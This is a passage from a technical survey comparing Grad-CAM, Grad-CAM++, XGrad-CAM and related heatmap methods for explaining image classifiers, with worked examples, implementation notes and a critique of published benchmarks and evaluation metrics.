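In this invented example, four channels have the same activations, (4, 0, 0, 0), so each channel's pattern is present only at the first of four positions. All four gradient maps have a mean of 0.1, but their values are distributed differently across the positions. The class score is linear in the activations and has no bias, so each channel's contribution to the score is its activation times its gradient at each position, summed over the four positions.

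| Channel | Gradients | Contribution to the score | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM+ | Grad-CAM++ | XGrad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0.4, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) | −1.2 | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.208 | −0.3 |

For channel 4, Grad-CAM++ drops the gradient of −0.3, divides 0.5 by 2 + 0.5 × 4, and divides each 0.1 by 2 + 0.1 × 4. The results are 0.125, 0.042 and 0.042, which add up to 0.208.

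Only the XGrad-CAM weights match the contributions. Multiplying each of them by the channel's total activation of 4 gives 0.4, 1.6, 0 and −1.2. Grad-CAM gives all four channels the same weight. Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ give the most weight to channel 4, the only one that lowered the score, because they discard its gradient at the position where the pattern is present and keep its gradients at the three positions where the pattern is absent.

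Channels 2 and 3 have the same gradients in a different order. Removing channel 2 would lower the score by 1.6, and removing channel 3 would change nothing. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM+ give these channels the same weight because they compute weights from the gradients alone. Grad-CAM++ does too, because it uses only the total of the activations and not their positions.

Grad-CAM++ also gives channel 1 a weight 50% larger than channel 2's, although the gradients of both add up to 0.4. Its formula turns each positive gradient $g$ into $g/(2 + gT_k)$, which levels off as $g$ grows, so the same total produces a larger weight when it is spread over more positions. This is awkward for a rule meant to help patterns that cover a small area. If all the gradients were 100 times smaller, the difference between the two weights would shrink to 0.6%.

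In this example the displayed heatmaps are identical, because all four channels light up the same position. To see the effect of the weights, move each channel's pattern to a position of its own, and move its gradients with it. None of the rules depends on the order of the positions, so the weights stay the same. Dividing each heatmap by its largest value gives:

| Rule | Channel 1's position | Channel 2's position | Channel 3's position | Channel 4's position |
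|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These gradients were chosen to make the rules disagree, so the example does not show how often they disagree in trained networks.

### The difference between Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM

The difference between the Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM weights has a simple formula. Write $\bar A^k$ and $\bar g^k$ for the means of channel $k$'s activations and gradients over its $Z$ positions. The covariance measures whether the two vary together across those positions:

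$$\mathrm{cov}(A^k, g^k) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\, g^k_{ij} - \bar A^k\, \bar g^k$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator of XGrad-CAM's weight by $Z$ turns both sums into means, and the definition of covariance then gives

$$w_k^{\text{XGrad-CAM}} = \frac{\bar A^k\,\bar g^k + \mathrm{cov}(A^k, g^k)}{\bar A^k} = w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM}} + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(A^k, g^k)}{\bar A^k}$$

In the example, the mean activation is 1 and the covariances between gradients and activations are 0, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4. Adding these to Grad-CAM's weight of 0.1 gives XGrad-CAM's weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0 and −0.3. The two rules agree whenever the covariance is zero, which happens if either the gradients or the activations are the same at every position, or if both vary but are uncorrelated.

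A covariance is a correlation $r$ times two standard deviations, so the difference between the weights is

$$r\,\sigma_g\,\frac{\sigma_A}{\bar A^k}$$

where $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_A$ are the standard deviations of the gradients and activations. The last factor is large for channels that are active in only a few places. If a channel has the same activation at $n$ positions and zero elsewhere, the factor is $\sqrt{Z/n - 1}$. On VGG-16's 14 × 14 grid, it is 6.9 for a channel active at 4 positions and 1 for a channel active at half of them. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM can therefore disagree most about channels that respond to small details.

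The heatmap changes only if the correction alters the ratios between the channels' weights. VGG-16's last pooling step passes gradients only to the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block. This tends to make the covariance positive in channels with positive gradients and negative in those with negative gradients. Part of the correction may then enlarge all the weights by a similar factor, and normalization cancels that enlargement.

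Ablation-CAM fits the same scheme. The version that Fu and colleagues tested divides the fall in the score by the channel's total activation. That fall equals the sum of activation times gradient plus the term $\zeta_k$, which collects the effects of units switching on or off. Therefore

$$w_k^{\text{Ablation-CAM}} = w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM}} + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(A^k, g^k)}{\bar A^k} + \frac{\zeta_k}{T_k}$$

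XGrad-CAM includes the covariance correction but not the last term, which one backward pass cannot supply.

### Networks with global average pooling

In a network that ends in global average pooling (GAP) and a single linear layer, both corrections are zero at the last feature maps. Every gradient in channel $k$ equals $w_k/Z$, where $w_k$ is the learned weight, so the covariance is zero. Removing the channel lowers the score by $w_k \bar A^k$, and dividing that by the total activation $Z\bar A^k$ gives $w_k/Z$ again. Fu and colleagues use this argument in their appendix to prove that Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM have identical weights in networks such as ResNet-101 and Inception-v3.

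Many users therefore choose between methods that give the same result. Fernandez's *Source code for torchcam.methods.gradient*, from the Python CAM library TorchCAM, illustrates XGrad-CAM with the last block of a ResNet-18. The usage example in *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the PyPI page for the *grad-cam* package, uses the last block of a ResNet-50. Anyone who follows either example with both Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM will get the same heatmap twice, apart from rounding.

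Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM also agree under a weaker condition, that the later layers receive only the mean of each feature map. Every activation in a channel then affects those layers equally, so the gradients are uniform within each channel, even if several fully connected layers follow the pooling or the user differentiates the softmax output. Ablation-CAM can still differ in these cases, because removing a channel may have a nonlinear effect.

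Grad-CAM++ gives different weights even when the linear layer follows the pooling directly. The earlier formula for positive learned weights extends to negative ones, for which the ReLU removes every gradient:

$$w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM++}} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k)}{2 + w_k\,\bar A^k}$$

Suppose three channels each have a mean activation of 1 and learned weights of 4, 1 and −1. Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM weight them in the ratio 4:1:−1. Grad-CAM++ gives them weights of 0.667, 0.333 and 0, so the strongest channel counts twice as much as the second instead of four times, and the channel that counted against the class is dropped.

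In a network with thousands of channels, the denominator usually stays close to 2, so dropping the negative channels should matter more than damping the strong ones. The effect may depend on the images. The ResNet gaps in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* were about a point or less, on ImageNet photographs that mostly show one object. *Integrated Grad-CAM* tested a ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC 2007, where images often contain several classes, and found larger gaps:

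| Measure on ResNet-50 (%) | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the heatmap's total inside the object | 60.08 | 47.78 |
| Average drop, keeping the top 15% of pixels (lower is better) | 35.80 | 41.77 |
| Increase in confidence | 36.58 | 32.15 |

Grad-CAM++ has no negative weights to darken objects of other classes, which may explain the 12.3-point gap in the first row. But the two studies also used different masking, and *Integrated Grad-CAM* did not test the effect of the missing negative weights separately.

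### What one weight per channel cannot show

Another channel has activations (2, 2, 0, 0) and gradients (1, −1, 0, 0), and the score is again linear. The first position raises the score by 2 and the second lowers it by 2, so a correct heatmap would highlight only the first.

Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM give this channel a weight of zero, so it disappears from the heatmap. Grad-CAM+ gives it 0.25 and Grad-CAM++ gives it 0.167, which makes both positions equally bright. No weight can make the channel's contribution differ between the two positions, because a weight of $w$ adds $2w$ to the heatmap at both. One weight per channel can reproduce the contribution of every position only if the gradient is the same wherever the channel is active.

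Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, describe the same limit using the dummy axiom from game theory, which requires that a feature with no effect on the output receive no credit. They treat positions as the features and show that Grad-CAM generally violates the axiom when gradients vary across positions. Their example is a function that compares two images but ignores the left half of one. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid, so its heatmap also highlights matching content in the ignored half.

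The other rules would have the same problem. If the activations stay at (2, 2, 0, 0) but the gradients change to (1, 0, 0, 0), the second position has no effect. The weights are then 0.25 for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM+, 0.167 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.5 for XGrad-CAM, and every heatmap gives the first two positions equal values. XGrad-CAM does this even though it satisfies both of its axioms in this example.

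XGrad-CAM does better when the features are channels instead of positions. In the four-channel example, it was the only rule to give no weight to channel 3, which had no effect on the score.

Other channels can correct some of these errors, as the dog channel did in the earlier cat-and-dog picture. This works only if a channel has different values at the two places and the rule allows negative weights.

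The more general solution is to give up the single weight. Several methods do this:

- HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient. In the example with gradients (1, −1, 0, 0), this gives (2, −2, 0, 0), and the final ReLU leaves only the first position.
- LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying, which gives (2, 0, 0, 0). The result is the same for a single channel, but LayerCAM's negative evidence cannot cancel brightness from other channels.
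- Hamilton and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the feature maps, with a baseline of zero, and credit each position separately. This also helps when the score has levelled off.
- Yamauchi (2024), in *Spatial Sensitive Grad CAM*, keeps a weight for each channel but multiplies the weighted feature map by a second map of how much each position matters. The method is for object detectors, where an explanation should highlight one detected object and not its neighbours of the same class.

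### Negative activations

Fu and colleagues assume that a ReLU has made all the activations in the target layer non-negative. Many newer networks instead use smooth functions such as SiLU and GELU. SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and GELU multiplies it by the standard normal distribution's cumulative probability at $x$. Both resemble a ReLU but give negative outputs for negative inputs, as low as about −0.28 for SiLU and −0.17 for GELU.

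Negative activations can distort XGrad-CAM's weight by bringing a channel's mean activation close to zero, because the method's correction divides the covariance by that mean. If the mean is negative, the weight can have the wrong sign. Suppose a channel has activations (1, −2) and gradients (0.5, 0.2). The products of activation and gradient sum to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the activations sum to −1, so XGrad-CAM's weight is −0.1 although both gradients are positive. The channel then adds (−0.1, 0.2) to the heatmap, which darkens the position that raised the score and brightens the one that lowered it. Grad-CAM's weight is 0.35, which gives both positions the correct sign.

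In a GAP network whose last feature maps come from a SiLU, the gradients are uniform within each channel, so they have no covariance with the activations for a small channel total to magnify. XGrad-CAM therefore still gives the same weights as Grad-CAM unless a channel's total is almost exactly zero.

For vision transformers, negative activations and varying gradients often occur together. The PyPI page suggests a normalization layer inside the last block as the target for ViT and Swin. Layer normalization shifts and scales the features at each position so that they average zero across the channels, then applies a learned scale and offset to each channel, so many of its outputs are negative. Attention and further layers come after it, so the gradients generally vary across positions. XGrad-CAM can compute weights there, but they can fall outside the range of the gradients.

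Removing a channel also has a less clear meaning in such a layer. After a ReLU, zero means the pattern is absent, but after layer normalization zero is a middle value, so setting a channel to zero may replace strong negative responses with average ones. This also affects Ablation-CAM, which measures the effect of setting a channel to zero.

### Smooth functions above the target layer

Smooth activation functions such as SiLU and GELU also break the identity behind XGrad-CAM, which requires each function's output to equal its slope times its input. For SiLU at an input of 1, the output is 0.731 and the slope is 0.928, so slope times input is 27% too large. For GELU, it is 29% too large at the same input. The absolute error shrinks towards zero for large positive or negative inputs and never exceeds about 0.44 for SiLU and 0.29 for GELU. Each unit's error passes through the layers above, where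 the errors can add up or cancel.

Only functions above the target layer cause this error. If the target layer's own SiLU is the last nonlinearity before pooling, the rest of the network is linear and the identity holds.

Layer normalization causes a larger failure. It divides the features at each position by their standard deviation, so doubling them all barely changes its output. If the score depends on the target layer only through a layer normalization immediately after it, doubling every activation barely changes the score either. The sum of activation times gradient is the rate at which the score changes as all the activations grow in proportion, so it must be practically zero.

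The values in XGrad-CAM's heatmap, before the final ReLU, add up to that sum. Their total is therefore close to zero whatever the class score is, and conservation fails almost completely. If the network normalizes each position separately, the products also cancel at each position, which would make the HiResCAM map nearly blank. Choosing a target layer after the normalization avoids this cancellation.

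### Small constants in the code

The constant that keeps XGrad-CAM from dividing by zero varies between programs. Fu and colleagues add $10^{-6}$, and Fernandez adds $10^{-8}$. A copy of the *grad-cam* package's file on Hugging Face, *AURA_CXR/pytorch_grad_cam/xgrad_cam.py*, adds $10^{-7}$.

After a ReLU, the choice of constant makes no visible difference. None of the constants prevents the large weights that negative activations can cause, because all three programs sum the signed activations. In the earlier example with activations (3, −2.9), the sum of 0.1 is far larger than any of the constants, so the weight is still about 59. Dividing by the sum of the activations' absolute values would keep the weight within the size of the largest gradient. But the channel's total in the heatmap would then no longer equal its linear contribution, and the formula was meant to make the two equal.

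### Grad-CAM++ in TorchCAM

TorchCAM's code for Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM follows the published formulas. Its code for Grad-CAM++ differs from the formula in its own documentation in two ways.

In the formula, the denominator of each pixel's coefficient contains the channel's total activation times the cubed gradient at that pixel. The code instead multiplies each pixel's activation by its cubed gradient and adds up the products, so every pixel in the channel gets the same sum.

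The division also appears to have no effect. The code selects the entries where the squared gradient is positive and divides them in place, but in PyTorch this selection creates a copy, so the division changes only the copy. The coefficient remains the squared gradient, and the channel's weight becomes the sum of its cubed positive gradients. The class for Smooth Grad-CAM++ in the same file divides in the ordinary way, which suggests that dividing a copy here is a mistake.

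Applied to the four channels from the start of the section, the three calculations give:

| Channel | Published formula | The code's denominator, if the division worked | The code as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.127 |

The last column comes from reading the code, not from running it. If the reading is right, doubling a channel's gradients multiplies its weight by eight, whereas the published formula at most doubles it. Channel 2 would get 16 times the weight of channel 1, rather than the two-thirds given by the published formula. Cubing therefore exaggerates the differences between channels, which the published formula reduces.

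The nbviewer notebook *4.3 Grad CAM PP* avoids both problems by writing the coefficient as $1/(2 + g^k_{ij}\,T_k)$. A comparison that used a version of TorchCAM with these lines may have tested a different rule under the name Grad-CAM++.

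## Independent comparisons and what their metrics reward

The target layer and the software can change a result as much as the weighting rule does. The most useful benchmarks therefore test all three rules on the same network and layer, and are run by people who proposed none of them, but few such benchmarks exist. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that papers on gradient-based methods do not all use the same benchmark. Poppi and colleagues (2021) and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) both test all three rules on VGG-16 with the full 50,000 ImageNet validation images, but their results differ widely.

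### Two tests on VGG-16

| Year | Weights | Average drop (%, lower is better) | Increase in confidence (%) | Brightness of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 15.65 |
| 2021 | Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 26.33 |
| 2021 | XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 4.09 | 13.68 |
| 2025 | Grad-CAM | 22.67 | 29.99 | 30.06 |
| 2025 | Grad-CAM++ | 22.44 | 26.65 | 31.90 |
| 2025 | XGrad-CAM | 20.42 | 32.51 | 30.98 |
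| 2025 | Random | 72.39 | 4.64 | 16.84 |

Brightness is the heatmap's average value on a scale where 100 means every pixel is fully bright. In the 2021 comparison, Grad-CAM++ ranked first by a wide margin and XGrad-CAM ranked last. In the 2025 comparison, the three rules' average drop scores were within 2.3 points of each other, and XGrad-CAM ranked first on both confidence measures.

The 2021 figures for Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM look like the result of a faulty setup. XGrad-CAM did no better than the 2025 baseline, which gives every channel a random weight between −1 and 1. Poppi and colleagues also ran an insertion test, which reveals an image's pixels from the brightest in the heatmap to the darkest and averages the network's confidence along the way. A rule that finds any evidence should beat a heatmap with the same value at almost every pixel, but that heatmap scored 35.70, while Grad-CAM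 scored 19.56 and XGrad-CAM 14.95.

One possible cause is the target layer, which Poppi and colleagues call the last convolutional layer. The 2025 table uses the output of the ReLU after that layer. When *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* used the convolution's output before the ReLU instead, XGrad-CAM's average drop rose to 77.24%, close to the 2021 figure. But Grad-CAM++'s average drop also rose, to 67.26%, about twice its 2021 figure, so the layer cannot fully explain the difference.

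The 2025 test is therefore better evidence about the rules, and it shows small differences between them. It also measured how much the network's confidence fell when the highlighted parts of each image were hidden, with a larger fall being better. Confidence fell by 40.24% for XGrad-CAM, 38.68% for Grad-CAM, 38.00% for Grad-CAM++ and 15.07% for random weights. XGrad-CAM's lead of 1.56 points over Grad-CAM is close to the 2.2 points that Fu and colleagues found with a similar test, so it is probably real on this network. Grad-CAM++ ranked first in their test but last of the three methods in this one.

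### Networks where two rules should tie

Both studies leave out XGrad-CAM at the last feature maps of networks with global average pooling, where it is the same as Grad-CAM. If a benchmark reports different scores for the two methods on a ResNet, it probably used another layer or implementation.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* shows how large the gap can become. It repeated the test at the last convolution, before the normalization and ReLU that follow it. These are the average drops:

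| Network | Grad-CAM (%) | Grad-CAM++ (%) | XGrad-CAM (%) | Random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.03 | 28.75 | 48.36 | 72.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.91 | 21.52 | 40.03 | 67.85 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 13.69 | 18.97 | 31.89 | 64.53 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 16.97 | 19.12 | 55.12 | 72.05 |

XGrad-CAM is affected most because negative activations can bring the sum it divides by close to zero. Suppose a channel's outputs at four positions are (3, −1, −1, −0.9), and they pass through only a ReLU before pooling. The gradient is some constant $c$ at the first position and zero at the others, where the ReLU is off. Grad-CAM's weight is $c/4$. XGrad-CAM divides $3c$ by the sum of the outputs, 0.1, and gets $30c$. If the last output falls from −0.9 to −1.1, the sum becomes −0.1 and the weight becomes $-30c$, although the ReLU's output and the class score stay the same.

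XGrad-CAM scores poorly on ResNets in this table, but it is the same method as Grad-CAM when applied one layer later, after the ReLU. The table alone therefore doesn't show that XGrad-CAM is a poor method for ResNets.

The choice of layer matters even more for Swin transformers. At the layer just before pooling, all the rules clearly beat random weights. At the first normalization layer of the last block, which the *grad-cam* package suggests as a target, none of the three beat random weights on increase in confidence, the fall in confidence when the highlighted parts were hidden, or a combined score described below.

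Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ can differ in GAP networks, but the two studies disagree here too. On the four GAP networks both tested, their average drops for Grad-CAM++ are within about 2 points of each other, but those for Grad-CAM differ by 16 to 24 points. On ResNet-50, for example, Poppi and colleagues report 32.99% for Grad-CAM and 12.82% for Grad-CAM++, while in the 2025 study both were close to 14% before pooling.

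Neither layer in the 2025 study reproduces the 2021 result for Grad-CAM, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of score is also an unlikely explanation, because the 2025 study differentiated the logit plus the log probability, and the gradient of that sum approaches the gradient of the logit alone as the network becomes confident. Something else in the setup must differ, and the large advantage of Grad-CAM++ in 2021 may come from how Grad-CAM was run.

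### A heatmap with no information

Poppi and colleagues designed their study to show that average drop and increase in confidence are poor measures. They built a deliberately useless method, Fake-CAM, whose heatmap is 1 everywhere except the top-left corner, where it is 0. Multiplying an image by this heatmap leaves it almost intact, so the network's confidence hardly changes. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM's average drop was 0.15%, far better than any real method's.

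Fake-CAM also had the highest increase in confidence, 45.51%. Changing one corner pixel slightly raises or lowers the confidence, and every rise counts, however small, so a useless heatmap can score close to 50%.

Their remedy is a combined score, ADCC, which adds two further measures. Complexity is the brightness in the table above, and lower is better. Coherency measures whether the method gives the same heatmap again when it sees only the image multiplied by its first heatmap. It is the correlation between the two heatmaps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. ADCC is a harmonic mean:

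$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean of three parts, so it is close to zero if any part is close to zero. One part is 1 minus complexity. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is 0.01%. On VGG-16, the ADCC is 53.52% for Grad-CAM, 75.65% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.29% for XGrad-CAM.

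On the other networks, Grad-CAM++ loses most of its advantage under the combined score, ADCC. Its average drop was less than half of Grad-CAM's on all six networks Poppi and colleagues tested, but each method had the higher ADCC on three of them. On ResNeXt-101, Grad-CAM scored 77.62% and Grad-CAM++ scored 74.61%. In the 2025 test on VGG-16, all three rules scored between 78 and 79%, with Grad-CAM++ slightly ahead because of its higher coherency.

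ADCC can also give a high score to an uninformative heatmap. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested a heatmap that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it scored about as well as real methods on both average drop and ADCC. Its ADCC is high because the heatmap never changes, which makes its coherency 1, and its complexity is only 0.5. If halving the images' brightness lowers the network's confidence by 10%, the ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or 73%.

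They also tested the metrics on images where the pixels that determine the class were known. They pasted small geometric shapes onto crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained networks to name the shape. All the classes had the same kinds of background, so only the shape's pixels could reveal the class. They then measured how well each metric's scores for ten explanation methods agreed with the overlap between heatmap and shape. Average drop agreed least, both here and on a second artificial dataset of birds. The small shapes put any metric that tolerates broad heatmaps at a disadvantage, but the result is consistent with the earlier Fake-CAM results.

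A metric called ROAD did much better. It removes the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap first, then starts again with the darkest, and compares the network's confidence in the two cases. It fills the gaps by blending in the surrounding pixels, which avoids black patches that the network never saw in training. ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, so making a heatmap brighter without changing that order does not improve its score. Domeniconi and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ but not Grad-CAM or XGrad-CAM, so their results do not rank the three rules.

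Deletion is the reverse of insertion and removes the brightest pixels first. Fake-CAM had the worst deletion score on all six networks and the worst insertion score on five. VGG-16 was the exception, for the reason already given. Some accounts therefore extend the criticism too far, such as *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023), which states that Poppi and colleagues showed how easily insertion and deletion scores can also be inflated.

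### Broad maps and discarded negative gradients

Average drop therefore favours Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+, which have no negative weights to darken the heatmap. In the six VGG-16 results for the three rules, average drop falls almost steadily as brightness rises, from 73.84% at a brightness of 13.68 to between 20 and 23% above 30. But brightness does not fully explain average drop. In the 2021 test, Score-CAM, which weights channels by running masked images through the network, had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM++ even though its heatmaps were darker.

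A broad heatmap may also be accurate. If the network used a dog's head, body and legs, a heatmap that shows only the head leaves out real evidence, and the fall in confidence correctly penalizes it. Poppi and colleagues' insertion and deletion scores support this view. Both scores depend on how the heatmap ranks the pixels and not directly on its brightness, and Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on both for all six networks. But the Grad-CAM scores come from the same runs that the later study could not reproduce.

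The 2025 results allow a more direct check. On the six GAP networks whose last feature maps come from a ReLU, the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps were 2.5 to 3.8 points brighter than Grad-CAM's. The average drop in confidence was slightly higher with Grad-CAM++, and the share of images on which confidence rose was 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points lower. Showing more of the evidence a network used should have preserved more confidence, so on these networks the added brightness seems to have fallen mostly on parts of the image that did not help.

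*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* calls Grad-CAM++ and similar methods good localizers rather than reliable explainers, because they tend to highlight whatever is in the foreground. Its example uses ResNet-18 and a photograph of a cat and a dog, with a heatmap computed for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. The network ranks this class as the least likely of all, so a good heatmap should avoid both animals. Average drop would not detect this kind of failure, because researchers normally compute it for the predicted or correct class. The criticism is consistent with the poor result for Grad-CAM++ when people had to tell two classes apart.

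### The reliability index of 2026

A more recent criticism concerns stability. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, argue that an explanation should change little in four situations: when the input contains slight noise, when two features carry the same information, when the model is retrained or updated slightly, and when the data shift slightly. They turn each requirement into a score,

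$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the explanations before and after the change. A score of 1 means that nothing changed. They conclude that Grad-CAM++ does not generally satisfy any of the four axioms.

The axiom on duplicated information does not suit heatmaps because it assumes one score per input feature, as in a table of measurements. If a table lists height in both inches and centimetres, merging the two columns should not change the explanation. A heatmap scores positions instead of named features, and Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the axiom is "not well-posed" for heatmaps without an extra rule for converting between the two. They still count this as a failure. By the same reasoning, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and every other heatmap method would fail.

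When a gradient crosses zero, the ReLU that Grad-CAM++ applies to the gradients doesn't change a weight abruptly, because the term it switches on or off is near zero at that point. With a coefficient of 1/2, for example, gradients of −0.001 and 0.001 contribute 0 and 0.0005. This contradicts their argument that the ReLU can cause noise by switching terms on or off. Abrupt changes do occur when a ReLU inside the network switches and the gradient itself jumps, but that affects Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM too.

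The argument about model updates and shifts in the data relies partly on the coefficient's denominator approaching zero. That is a concern for vision transformers, but after a ReLU layer it does not affect the weights in the formula most software uses.

"Does not generally satisfy" means only that the axioms are not guaranteed to hold. The summary table in the same appendix is milder than the proposition, since it marks only the duplicated information axiom as failed and the other three as conditional.

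The measurements cover two of the four situations:

| Method | Score under input noise | Score under model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| SHAP | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.87 | 0.77 |

SHAP and DeepLIFT, like integrated gradients, divide the model's output among its input features. Grad-CAM++ has the lowest score in both columns, but only by 0.01. Gaps this small may depend on how the explanations are scaled. A score of 0.87 corresponds to a distance of 0.15, so if all the explanation's values were ten times larger and the distance grew in proportion, the score would be 0.40. Sengupta and colleagues found that the order of methods changed little when they switched between three distance measures, but even a slight change could reverse a difference of 0.01.

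Sengupta and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or XGrad-CAM, so their results cannot show that Grad-CAM++ is less stable than either. As they point out, their index also gives a perfect score to an explanation that never changes, so Fake-CAM would be rated perfectly reliable.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test of the three rules would hold four things fixed.

- **Layer.** Every rule should use the same activations, taken after a ReLU. The layer must be one where gradients vary within a channel, such as the last one in VGG-16 or an earlier one in a ResNet. The last layer of a GAP network is still useful for checking the software.
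- **Score.** The gradients should come from the same output. Grad-CAM++ is the most sensitive to this choice, because its coefficients depend on the size of the gradients.
- **Normalization.** The same steps should turn the weighted sums into values between 0 and 1, in the same order.
- **Map area.** Each heatmap should leave the same amount of the image visible.

Area is the hardest factor to control. One solution is to keep the brightest half of the pixels for every method. Wang et al. and Desai and Ramaswamy both did this, but their results for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ conflict. Another solution is to give every heatmap the same set of values, with 1 for the brightest pixel, a slightly lower value for the next brightest, and so on. Only the order of the pixels could then affect the result. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM set many positions to exactly zero, but these ties could be broken using the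 weighted sums from before the final ReLU.

Random channel weights would make a useful baseline because they show how much of a score comes from the feature maps alone. Testing a class that is absent from the image would reveal which methods highlight the foreground regardless of the target class.

No published comparison of the three rules appears to meet all four conditions. The VGG-16 test in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* comes closest. It used the same layer, score and procedure for all the rules, and the average brightness of their maps differed by less than 2 points, although the test was not designed to keep it equal.
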